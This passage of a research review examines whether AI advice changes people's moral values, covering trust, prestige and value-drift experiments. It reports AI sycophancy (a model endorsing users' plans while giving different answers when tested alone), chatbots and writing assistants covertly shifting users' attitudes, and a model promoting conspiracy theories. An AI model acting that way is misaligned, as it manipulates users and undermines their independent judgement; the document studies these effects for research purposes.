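Landes and colleagues answer the objection by distinguishing deference from learning through reasons. Suppose a friend tells you not to buy an expensive mountain bike. You may not trust her taste in bikes, but she reminds you that you only want to cycle five flat, paved miles to work. You can then see for yourself that the bike would be slow and uncomfortable. An AI could likewise give reasons for its moral advice, and its user would gain understanding as well as an answer.

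The complaint that language models don't care about the truth has less force if users judge the reasons for themselves, because the source of the reasons then matters less. In practice, though, people often change their minds partly because of the reasons and partly because they trust the adviser.

But an adviser can still influence people through its choice of reasons. Mercier observes that a political book can seem persuasive but mislead because its author has selected the evidence. Someone who carefully weighs five good reasons cannot weigh a sixth that the AI left out. A Socratic adviser can similarly influence which questions its user thinks about. People who consulted several advisers, or talked it over with friends, would be more likely to hear what one adviser omitted.

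The defence also depends on what users do with the reasons they get. The experiments by Landes and colleagues suggest that people often defer to AI advice that merely seems good enough. Even someone who weighed every reason carefully might end up with values that others would not call an improvement, so defenders of moral advisors also need to explain which changes are legitimate.

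## Whether people treat AI as a source worth copying

AI can change values through copying only if people adopt its judgements as their own. Most of the research concerns moral advice, and it measures several responses that are easy to confuse. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to forgive her brother, who never repaid a loan. She might rate the answer highly because she thinks it is wise and well written. She might trust the chatbot, believing that it wouldn't mislead her. She might follow its advice, forgiving her brother because the chatbot recommended it. Or she might admire the chatbot as she would a respected aunt.

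People can have any of these responses without the others. Drivers follow a satnav without admiring it, and many readers enjoy an advice column without taking its advice. Prestige bias is the tendency to follow sources one admires, so high ratings for AI's answers are not evidence that AI has prestige.

### Ratings with and without a label

When people don't know who wrote a piece of moral advice, they tend to rate AI advice at least as highly as an expert's. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They judged GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally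 nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such results should be treated with some skepticism because the column's questions are so difficult.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) included better-qualified judges. Its pilot study had 187 participants: 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and 18 ethics experts, five of them clergy. The researchers took 20 dilemmas from Appiah's column and showed GPT-4 one of his replies so that the styles would match. Participants who chose between his advice and GPT-4's without knowing the source preferred GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The experts preferred it 55.5 per cent of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out an even split. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes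 and colleagues, 2024) also found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above people's when they did not know the source.

Meincke and colleagues then divided 642 people into three groups. The first read only the dilemmas, and would rather ask ChatGPT than a human expert in 27.4 per cent of cases. The second read both pieces of advice, correctly labelled, and found the AI's more useful in 46.8 per cent of cases. The third read the same advice without labels and chose the AI's in 53.7 per cent of cases.

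The rise from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent is hard to interpret because the question changed from whose advice people wanted to whose was more useful. Comparing the second and third groups avoids this problem and shows that knowing a machine had written the advice made people about seven percentage points less likely to choose it. If AI had prestige, this knowledge should have made the advice more attractive.

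Similarly, *A moral Turing test*, from Google DeepMind, found that people agreed less with moral judgements they believed were written by an AI, regardless of who had written them. But the experimenters did not assign these beliefs, so some participants may have disliked a judgement first and then concluded that an AI had written it.

### Trust depends on the alternative

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies, with 2,604 people in total, which found that people were averse to AI moral advisors. In the first study, 1,008 people in Britain considered dilemmas about killing one person to save several. In one dilemma, people are hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar, and someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby to keep the soldiers from finding them. Participants then read a recommendation from a human or AI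 advisor, with a one-sentence justification.

Participants trusted the AI less than the human even when it gave the same advice. They were also less willing to rely on it for other issues, and they blamed people more for following it. Their trust depended heavily on whether the advisor shared their view. But when they agreed with an AI, they were less confident than with a human that they would agree again on a different problem. Prestige has nearly the opposite effect, leading people to expect that someone who was right once will be worth hearing on the next question.

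Blame for following AI could also keep it from gaining prestige, because prestige grows when people can see others deferring to someone. People who expect criticism may follow AI quietly, so others won't learn from their example.

*Robots in the moral loop* reports similar doubts among participants in a field study of military decisions. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others agreed with the robot's advice but gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

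A more recent experiment, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), found the reverse. People entered a lottery for £97 and said how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisors. People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human. The gap was 0.92 standard deviations, so the AI's average rating was higher than about four-fifths of the ratings for human advisors.

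The most likely explanation is that the AI in the lottery experiment was compared with a weaker human source. Myers and Everett described a human expert who drew on extensive training. The human in the lottery experiment was a stranger who wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026) found the same pattern in China and the United States, where people trusted AI less than those close to them but more than those they weren't close to. AI may therefore gain the most influence over people who don't have anyone better to ask.

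### Trust without influence

The trusted AI had no clear effect on what people gave. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance. The reported statistics imply that the AI could still have lowered donations by as much as £10, or raised them by about £1, compared with no advice.

Maier and colleagues found a probable reason in the transcripts. The AI endorsed the participant's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisors. The amounts it suggested averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisors' suggestions. Yet when Maier and colleagues asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation it moved towards what people already wanted, so they had little to copy.

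This matters for anyone who tries to predict value drift by testing models in isolation. The worked example of people copying an AI assumed that the AI expressed the same view to everyone. A system that gives away all the money in a test but then tells each user that £30 is generous would change people's values much less than its test answers suggest.

### Influence without trust

People can also follow an AI they trust less than a human. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports on 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones, but they still tended to shift their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties and rules rather than the best overall outcome.

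Landes and colleagues examined this gap in three experiments in Britain, using everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice about each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants believed the author was Frederick Shields, who held a PhD in philosophy. Those who read altruistic advice gave answers about 13 points more altruistic than those who read selfish advice. The supposed author made no detectable difference, although participants rated Shields as more reliable than the AI (58 against 51 out of 100).

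"Equally persuasive" fairly summarizes the averages, but the experiment was too small to establish equality. The margin of error on the difference between the two authors was about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice. Wolff's dissertation at the University of Regensburg makes the finding more credible. Across four studies, AI and human moral advice had about the same effect, and people were more likely to revise a decision if they found the advice helpful.

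### A bad record and absurd reasons

The second experiment tested whether an AI's past performance affects its influence. Landes and colleagues told 490 people they were helping test a new system called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o with special instructions. Participants first answered a dilemma by themselves, then asked AdviceAI for advice on problems of their own choosing. One version gave sensible answers and the other gave useless ones. For example, the useless version advised a participant whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant.

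Participants noticed the difference, rating the quality of the sensible version 38 on average and the useless one −33, on a scale from −50 to 50. Then both groups returned to the original dilemma and read the same well-written advice, which they believed AdviceAI had just produced.

| Advice on the dilemma | Average shift after sensible answers | Average shift after useless answers |
|---|---|---|
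| Altruistic | 6 points towards altruism | 11 points towards altruism |
| Selfish | 18 points towards selfishness | 18 points towards selfishness |

These shifts come from the coefficients in Landes and colleagues' statistical model. Adding the two rows gives a total effect of about 24 points for the AI with the good record and 29 for the AI with the bad one. The AI with the bad record was, if anything, more persuasive, though chance could explain the difference. Given the margin of error, a good record is unlikely to have added more than about 5 points. This is stronger evidence against sensitivity to the source than the first experiment provides.

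However, the good advice partly repaired AdviceAI's reputation. By the end, participants who had seen the useless answers rated its quality at about zero, up from −33, so they may have decided that it had improved. They still trusted it less than the other group did and were less willing to follow it in future, even though its advice had just influenced both groups equally.

The third experiment, with 663 people, tested whether reasons matter. Everyone used the sensible version of AdviceAI and then read a recommendation to choose the selfish option. One group also read good reasons for it, a second read a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and a third read nonsense, such as the claim that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

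The difference in persuasiveness between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant. People who saw no reasons moved about 7 points towards the selfish option, and the combined average implies that those who saw good reasons moved about 10, so good reasons may have been slightly more persuasive. Absurd reasons appeared to backfire, as people who saw them moved 7 points towards altruism. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this and advise caution about it.

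The experiment also had no control group that answered the same question twice without advice. People might become a little more selfish on a second reading anyway, which would make a bare recommendation look more persuasive than it was. But Landes and colleagues cite an independent experiment by Krügel and colleagues (2026) in which adding a short justification to ChatGPT's advice again made no difference.

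Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept a recommendation if it "seems good enough". People look for signs that something is wrong and defer if they find none. This fits only half of the theory of epistemic vigilance, which holds that people check both the plausibility of a claim and its source. Participants noticed that the sentient laptops were implausible, but any check on the source had no visible effect.

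People also seem to misjudge what influences them. Most participants in the third experiment said the AI had not affected their answers. Those who read good reasons reported rethinking their answers more than those who read none, but their answers did not change detectably more. Surveys that ask people whether AI influences their values could therefore miss much of its influence.

### The difference between influence and prestige

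Prestige is only one way to gain influence. Prestige bias would make people selective about whom they follow, but the participants in these experiments followed advice without being selective about its source. AI may therefore not need prestige to influence people's values, as long as people ask for advice and receive a plausible answer.

Distrust of AI may do less to stop people copying it than one would expect. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that the public trusts AI little and its makers even less. Someone who shares this distrust may still ask a chatbot about a family quarrel at two in the morning, when nobody else is awake, and follow its advice.

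A source without prestige also influences fewer of a person's beliefs and habits. The girl in Henrich's example admires the hunter, so she also prays and eats carrots as he does. A man who takes a chatbot's advice about his laptop without admiring it has no such reason to adopt its other views. It would change his values only through its answers to his questions, so drift would depend on how often people asked AI moral questions and how consistent its answers were.

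The findings also weaken Davidson's safeguard, which relied on people abandoning cultural sources that served them badly. In the AdviceAI experiment, a run of useless answers did not reduce the system's influence. But the participants had to see its final recommendation. Outside a laboratory, most people would stop using a system that gave such answers and would never see the sensible advice that followed. A source's record may affect whether people consult it more than how they respond to its answers.

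These results don't refute the theory of prestige. Anyone can form a view on a question about an uncle and a laptop, and the players in Brand and colleagues' quiz also relied little on prestige when they could judge by scores. Prestige might matter more for unfamiliar questions, such as what people owe to digital minds. A PhD is a sign of status and a run of good answers is a sign of success, but none of these experiments varied the theory's central cue, which is how many other people respected or followed the AI.

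### Signs of admiration outside the laboratory

Many people now ask AI for the kind of advice they once got from people they respected. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports on a British poll by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. More than half of the adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family. These adults had chosen to ask AI, so they probably thought better of it than the average adult, or worse of their families. Companies have also built AI services for spiritual advice. Fortune's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming spiritual advisers for millions, data shows* (2026) gives GitaGPT and ChatwithGod as examples. Their makers chose names that borrow prestige from religion, which suggests that they don't expect AI's own reputation to be enough.

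AI's visible successes are the strongest reason to expect its prestige to grow. People who could not follow AlphaGo's moves could still see that it had won, and a success in mathematics could impress people who do not understand the proof. Several of the experiments on moral advice were run when models were weaker, so their participants' low opinion of AI may already be out of date.

Such a success gives AI prestige only if people start deferring to AI because others do. The public might instead admire the people who built the system and see the AI as their tool.

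### A direct test of AI prestige

An experiment on AI prestige would have to vary other people's regard for an AI while keeping its advice the same. It could adapt Brand and colleagues' quiz. Participants would answer moral questions by themselves, read advice from an AI and answer again. Before reading the advice, some would learn how many earlier participants had chosen to consult that AI, or that people they respected did so. Others would see its score on factual questions, and the rest would learn nothing about it. To test whether any effect was specific to AI, the experiment would also include the same advice from a human. Another group would answer twice without advice, to measure how much people change their minds anyway.

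Prestige bias and the "good enough" rule make different predictions about such an experiment.

| What the experimenters change | If AI gains influence through prestige | If people accept whatever seems good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learn that many respected people consult the AI | They move further towards its advice | They move no further |
| Participants see that its earlier answers were poor | They move less | They move just as far if the new advice looks sensible |
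| Consulting the AI costs time or money | They pay more to consult it when others respect it | Other people's respect makes no difference |
| The AI mentions an opinion on a subject nobody asked about | They adopt that opinion more often when others respect the AI | Other people's respect makes no difference |

Looking at what people give up to consult an AI would help to separate admiration from convenience. Someone who waits ten minutes for a particular AI when another is available immediately is behaving more like the learners in Henrich and Gil-White's account, who give something up for access to a good teacher, than someone who uses whichever chatbot is already open.

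The unrequested opinion would test whether people copy an admired AI as broadly as the girl copies the hunter. It should be about something participants don't care much about at first, since a single remark is unlikely to change a strongly held view.

The experiment would also have to be large. The AdviceAI study's reported figures imply that individual shifts had a standard deviation of up to about 30 points. Researchers would then need roughly 560 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point effect of prestige. They could avoid inventing popularity figures by running several sessions in parallel and showing each new participant the real choices of earlier participants in the same session. Some AIs would become popular partly by luck, and the researchers could see whether people followed those AIs more.

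## Whether copying a machine's methods also transmits its values

People who copy an AI's methods might keep their own values. Researchers have studied how methods pass from machines to people, and then from person to person, in laboratory games and professional Go. They have apparently not yet studied whether values pass on in this way.

### Two experiments with machine strategies

The first experiment comes from *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022). The 177 participants had 15 seconds to plan an eight-move route through a small network, where each move won or lost points. People tend to avoid routes that include a big loss, even when the loss leads to bigger gains. The researchers therefore designed an algorithm with the opposite tendency and tuned it to play about as well as people overall.

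The experiment had 1,600 transmission chains of eight players, with two chains for each of 800 networks. Each player watched the previous player's route and saw its score before choosing a route through the same network. In half of the chains, the second player was the algorithm. Players did not know whether they were watching a person or an algorithm.

On networks where avoiding losses lowered the total score, the person right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than players in all-human chains. The next person's advantage was about 13 points, which could be due to chance, and later players had none. After adjusting for scores, Brinkmann and colleagues found that players copied about 17 per cent fewer moves from the algorithm than from people. Since players didn't know the source, they must have been reacting to the routes themselves. Players in all-human chains also copied routes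 with big losses slightly less.

A partly different team got a more lasting result. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, gave 1,155 people larger networks and ten moves. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn up to 2,000 points, from ten gains of 200. But a player who first accepted three losses of 50 could reach links worth 400 each, and earn up to

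7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650

The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had learned the game by trial and error in about five minutes. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. They then practised on four networks, watching the chosen player's solution and repeating it before trying for themselves. Later they faced new networks, so they could not rely on memorised routes alone.

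In the all-human populations, one of 600 participants discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that started with machines, 90 per cent of the first learners chose a machine to learn from. The strategy lasted until the final generation in nine of these 15 populations. Final-generation players in the populations that started with machines scored about 229 points more per network than those in the all-human ones. Many players also understood the strategy, since between 30 and 50 per cent in each generation described it in writing.

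"Lasted" has a modest meaning here. A population qualified if its best players kept scoring above 2,000, even if others never learned the strategy.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Whom people could learn from | The previous player | One of five players, chosen by score |
| The machine's skill | About the same as people's overall | Far above people's |
| Practice with the machine's solutions | One viewing | Four networks, with feedback |
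| What happened to the machine's strategy | Its benefit soon disappeared | It lasted in nine of 15 populations |

There are too many differences for the comparison to show which one mattered most. A simulation by the second team suggests that choosing whom to copy was important. Simulated learners who copied the highest scorer could preserve a strategy that only machines were likely to discover, but adding machines made no lasting difference when learners copied someone at random.

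Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to change human culture. People must be unlikely to find it by themselves, they must be able to learn it, and it must be clearly better than what they already do. Their pilot studies suggest that few strategies meet both of the first two conditions, since people found simple strategies unaided and could not learn long, precise ones. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has not met the second condition. Scientists use its predictions but have not gained new intuitions from it about how proteins fold.

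*Nature Communications* published the second experiment in 2026. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), study co-leader Thomas Eisenmann says the results suggest that machine discoveries may help people develop new skills if people can understand them. He presents this as an alternative to the often-discussed possibility that AI will make humans more dependent.

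### Go and chess

Professional Go meets all three conditions. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 and found that the quality of human play rose after AlphaGo. Scientific American reports that before AlphaGo, professionals' new moves contributed less to good play, on average, than familiar ones. Afterwards, players introduced new moves earlier in their games.

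Other researchers replayed 300 years of human games and checked how often a strong program would have made the same moves. Agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available. After seeing only a few examples, chess grandmasters have applied strategic concepts that researchers extracted from an AI system.

Go professionals still train with these programs every day, so we can't tell from their games whether the new strategies would survive without machines. The second network experiment is better evidence on that question, because the machines were present only at the start. But most people who learn from chatbots will be able to go back to them, as Go players do. In a simulation by the first network team, improvements faded after a single contact with algorithms but lasted when contact was regular.

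None of this research measured values. The second network game came closest, because accepting early losses for later gains resembles patience. But the researchers measured only scores, moves and descriptions of the strategy. They didn't test whether players who learned the strategy also became more willing to save money.

### Why values are different

Many values are easy to learn. For example, someone can explain in one sentence the view that animals' suffering matters as much as people's. Chatbots also learn from human writing, so they mostly express values that some people already hold.

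The harder condition to meet is that a discovery must be clearly better. Values usually don't produce a score the way strategies in a game do. Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot about her life and comes to care more about her family and less about her career. Two years later, she earns less and sees more of her children. Whether the change was a success depends on which of the two values she uses to judge it.

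This might protect people's values. The players who learned from machines chose them for their scores, without knowing they were machines, so they weren't acting out of admiration for AI. Without scores, people would have less reason to choose the machine. The first network experiment also suggests that people may drop methods that go against their inclinations, even when those methods work.

But the lack of a score could also make people's values easier to influence. Prestige theory predicts that people rely most on prestige when they cannot see success for themselves. No low score would warn them that they had copied a bad value. An AI famous for its mathematics might then influence people's moral views, if prestige carries over from one domain to another.

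### Evidence that prestige stays within a domain

In *Prestige-biased cultural learning* (2012), Chudek, Heller and colleagues tested this with three- and four-year-olds. In their first experiment, 23 children watched a video of two adults playing with a toy in different ways while two bystanders looked at only one of them. The children also saw each adult alone, choosing food before the bystander scene, then using another toy, choosing a drink and naming an object after it. The odds that a child would copy an adult were more than twice as high if the bystanders had watched her. The effect extended to food and drink, although the bystanders had seen her only with a toy.

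The second experiment, with 48 children, was a better test. Some children saw bystanders watch one of two women use objects such as crayons, and others saw bystanders watch her eat and drink. Children copied the watched woman about 69 per cent of the time when tested in the same domain, and about 52 per cent of the time, close to chance, when tested in the other.

The children mostly could not say whom the bystanders had watched, and they didn't prefer her as a playmate. Chudek and colleagues suggest that prestige bias works outside children's awareness. If the same is true of adults, asking people whether they admire an AI might not reveal how much its popularity affects them.

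Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, found a similar preference in adults. They adapted the quiz from the earlier prestige study and gave it to 397 people, with questions on art, geography, languages and estimating weights. In the first round, players who wanted to copy someone could see the others' scores on the current topic. In the second, they had to choose between two kinds of information about the others.

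| Choice of information | What players preferred | Estimated chance of choosing it | Questions on which players copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times copied on this topic, or on a different topic | This topic | 95% | 18% |
| Times copied on this topic, or on all topics | This topic | 94% | 20% |
| Times copied on all topics, or on a different topic | All topics | 92% | 14% |
| Times copied on a different topic, or a random ID number | A different topic | 89% | 7% |

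The estimated chances are converted from Brand and colleagues' log-odds. The last row, which matters most for AI, shows that players used prestige from an unrelated topic when they had no better information, but they seldom copied anyone at all. People may therefore give some weight to a famous mathematician's moral opinions and still prefer to rely on their own.

Prestige from another topic was also somewhat useful in this quiz, because people who did well on one topic tended to do well on others. Skill at mathematics is much less clearly linked to good values, especially in a machine.

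### Evidence that prestige spreads

Henrich and colleagues argue that prestige in one domain carries over to others. Their best field evidence comes from Yasawa Island in Fiji, where researchers asked villagers whom they would learn from. Villagers were about seven times as willing to learn about yams from someone they considered the best yam grower. They were also two to three times as willing to learn from that person about fishing and medicinal plants, even after the researchers adjusted for how much villagers thought the person knew about those subjects.

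This suggests that prestige spreads from one skill to another but weakens as it does. But growing yams, fishing and using medicinal plants all take practical knowledge, and someone who is good at one might well be good at another. The study doesn't show that villagers would adopt a good yam grower's views on how to treat strangers.

Henrich and colleagues also cite the food and drink result from Chudek's first experiment, but they don't mention the near-chance result from the second. Chudek's children saw only a few short videos of strangers, whereas the Fijian villagers had known one another for years, and prestige might need that long to spread.

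Lightner and Hagen (2021), in *Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust*, studied the effect of prestige among Maasai herders in Tanzania, using a decision where a mistake would be expensive. They asked 225 people to imagine being advised to move their animals to good pasture about a day's walk away. Some heard that the adviser had *nkanyit*, a form of respect that people in the area associated with owning cattle, supporting a large family and having good character. Others heard that they knew from their own experience that the adviser was generally knowledgeable.

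Both groups had similarly low trust in the advice. In the first group, 82 per cent said they would check the pasture before moving their animals, compared with 86 per cent in the second. People in households short of food trusted the advice more, perhaps because they had more reason to take a risk.

Lightner and Hagen conclude that their results don't support prestige bias. But they compared a respected adviser with a knowledgeable one, so herders might still have preferred a respected adviser to one with no reputation. *Nkanyit* can also imply fear, which the theory treats as a sign of dominance. And herders can check advice about a pasture by going to look, but nobody can check a value that way, so the study is better evidence about advice that people can test than about values.

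### Admired people and family life

Famous people sometimes influence serious decisions outside the work that made them famous. Henrich and colleagues give the example of the actor Angelina Jolie, who wrote in the *New York Times* about having a double mastectomy after learning she carried a gene variant linked to breast cancer. Over the next six months, thousands of women in five countries asked for genetic screening. They may have trusted Jolie because she was famous, but she also told them about a test they could take. Women who already valued their health could have acted on that information without changing their values.

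Brazilian television offers evidence closer to family values. The economists Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea, in *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), used the fact that the Globo network reached different parts of Brazil at different times. Its soap operas mostly showed small families, and women in areas that received the network had fewer children. The effect was strongest among poorer women. Viewers watched for entertainment, much as people now use chatbots for help with work.

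But the number of children a woman has does not directly measure her values. Some viewers may have come to want smaller families, while others may have wanted them already and gained the confidence to go against their relatives' wishes. Seeing many small families on television might have influenced either group, whether or not they admired the characters.

The evidence that people copy generosity is better. Henrich and colleagues cite field experiments in which people who saw others give blood, help stranded motorists or donate to charity became more likely to do so themselves. In some laboratory studies, the effects on altruism lasted for weeks. These experiments show that social learning can change behaviour that expresses values, but not that people prefer to learn values from those they admire for something else.

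### What this means for a general-purpose AI

A general-purpose chatbot makes the boundaries between domains harder to see. People knew AlphaGo as a Go program and had no reason to ask it about other subjects, such as marriage. A chatbot answers questions about tax, poetry and grief in the same window and much the same style, so its users might attribute all these answers to one general ability.

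Brand and colleagues suggest that people distinguish less finely between domains they don't know well. Someone unfamiliar with science might ask a biologist about physics because biologists and physicists are both "scientists", while a scientist would ask a physicist. Similarly, people who know little about AI might take its success in mathematics as a sign of wisdom. People who had often seen it write good code and give bad personal advice would be more likely to treat coding and advice as separate skills.

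### A transmission chain for values

The closest existing experiment is Jiménez and Mesoudi's (2020) *Prestige does not affect the cultural transmission of novel controversial arguments*, which put 192 British participants in chains of four. Each participant read one argument for replacing textbooks with tablets and one against, then wrote down what they remembered for the next person. The supposed sources of the arguments differed in prestige and in how relevant their expertise was, but neither difference reliably affected how accurately people passed the arguments on. The experiment measured whether people remembered the arguments, not whether they accepted them.

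An experiment on values could begin with an AI that teaches a useful skill, such as planning a budget, and expresses a value along the way, such as that people should save for their children before spending on themselves. The first learners would then teach the skill to others, who would never use the AI. The first learners would choose what else to mention, because they might adopt the value without passing it on. Derex and colleagues note that biases can affect what people notice, remember and choose to pass on, so researchers would need to measure each stage.

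Everyone would also answer questions about their values, including dilemmas unrelated to budgeting, before and after the lesson. Without those dilemmas, researchers might mistake a participant who was only repeating the AI's remark about saving for one who had come to care more about family.

The researchers would vary the quality of the AI's budgets while keeping its remarks the same. If people adopted the AI's value more often when its budgets were better, that would support the idea that values spread along with skills. Some chains would start with a human teacher for comparison.

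The chains should also start from opposite values, with the AI favouring family in some and personal freedom in others. In many chain experiments, stories, drawings and norms end up much the same wherever they start, because each person changes them slightly towards what people find natural. If the two sets of chains converged, human inclinations would have outweighed the AI's influence, but if they stayed apart, the AI's values would have persisted after it left the chain.

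The experiment would need to be large, because even a strong initial effect could shrink quickly. Suppose that the first learner moves 20 points on a 100-point scale and that each later person keeps a fraction f of the previous person's shift. Four people later, the shift is

20 × f⁴

At f = 0.9, about 13 points remain. In the first network experiment, the advantage fell from 31 points to 13 in one step, so f was about 0.43. At that rate, less than one point would remain, and the researchers would probably miss it.

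Participants should answer the questions again some weeks later. Henrich and colleagues point out that followers may copy a leader in the moment and later return to what they learned as children. In their mathematical model, copying a leader can spread cooperation through large groups only if some of the copied behaviour lasts.

A simple chain also gives each person only one teacher. In an experiment that Derex and colleagues describe, information survived better when people learned once from each of two teachers than when they learned twice from the same one. Researchers could let participants choose among several teachers, or let every generation consult the AI again. Letting every generation consult the AI would be closer to ordinary life, but it could not show whether people would keep passing on the AI's values without further contact with the AI.

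## Whether talking with AI shifts values, and for how long

Even if people take on an AI's values, a population's values will drift only if the change outlasts the conversation. Three experiments from 2026 tested whether it does. Rahman and colleagues found a shift in value priorities that faded within minutes. A team in Hong Kong and another led from Cambridge reported changes in moral judgement that were still present two weeks later. Earlier research had mostly measured opinions on particular issues and beliefs about facts.

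### Earlier work on opinions and beliefs

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote a social media post with help from a model whose suggestions favoured one side of a debate. They argued for that side more often than people who wrote without the model, and they also favoured it more in a survey afterwards. Even those who spent five minutes on the five required sentences shifted towards that side, so haste does not explain the effect.

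*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Autocomplete suggestions already appear in Gmail, Google Docs and social media, which was one reason for the study, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Scientific American reports that warning people about the bias did not help. Bhat (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, suggests why people miss the influence. Writers spent much of their effort judging the AI's suggestions instead of forming their own ideas, yet they felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

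Those surveys came soon after the writing, so they cannot show how long the changes lasted. Research on conspiracy theories followed people for longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect remained two months later. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that such conversations reduced belief even when people thought they were talking to a human.

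AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a theory. In one experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, the people who had been persuaded believed the theory slightly less than they had at the start. Arguing for a theory had little effect on the mock social media posts people wrote, so people may adopt a belief without spreading it to others.

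### A shift in value priorities that faded

Rahman and colleagues asked 200 American adults to advise people facing three real dilemmas from Reddit. One was the job offer in another city described earlier. In the second, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old had agreed to rent a home two hours away, although his family relied on him to pay half their rent and care for a disabled sibling.

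Each participant gave advice on three dilemmas, the first and third alone and the second after using AI. For the second dilemma, 150 people talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the AI to act as a "thinking partner" that helped people reason without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 people read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words, which restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The comparison therefore measures the effect of talking with AI relative to reading AI-written text.

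After each dilemma, participants filled in a third of Schwartz's 57-item values questionnaire, so nobody saw the same item twice. Each item describes a person, and participants rate how similar they are to that person from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each participant's average rating from the scores, because someone who gives every item a 5 ranks the values no differently from someone who gives every item a 3. They then calculated

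personal focus = (4O + 3E)/7 − (C + T)/2

where O is openness to change, E is self-enhancement, C is conservation and T is self-transcendence. The weights 4 and 3 are the numbers of items that measure O and E. A positive score means that someone puts their own interests ahead of their relations with others.

After the conversations, personal focus rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than in the control group, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the increase came from self-enhancement. People gave more weight to ambition but did not report caring much less about others. The shift was about as large as those in earlier experiments where researchers deliberately tried to change people's values.

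By the last dilemma, no group differed detectably from the control group. Participants spent about six minutes on that task, so the shift faded quickly. But the reported figures imply that about a third of the gap closed because personal focus kept rising in the control group. They also imply a margin of error of about a quarter of a point, so the experiment could have missed a smaller lasting shift.

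The conversation groups also spent 12.4 to 13.7 minutes on the middle task, while the control group spent 9.1. Thinking about a dilemma for longer might have shifted people's priorities even without AI. All three dilemmas set personal interests against social ones, so we do not know whether conversations about other topics, such as religious tradition, would have a similar effect. Participants were also advising strangers, and might respond differently to a chatbot's questions about their own lives.

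People who rated the AI more highly did not shift detectably more, which fits the earlier finding that people can follow AI advice without trusting the AI. The participants' rankings of values also did not become detectably more alike.

### Moral judgements after two weeks

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a chatbot meant to persuade. In the study, 53 adults in Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, were shown eight short scenarios. In one, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, and in another, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved.

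They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change their rating without telling them it was doing so. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each scenario again immediately afterwards, and 47 of them rated them again about two weeks later.

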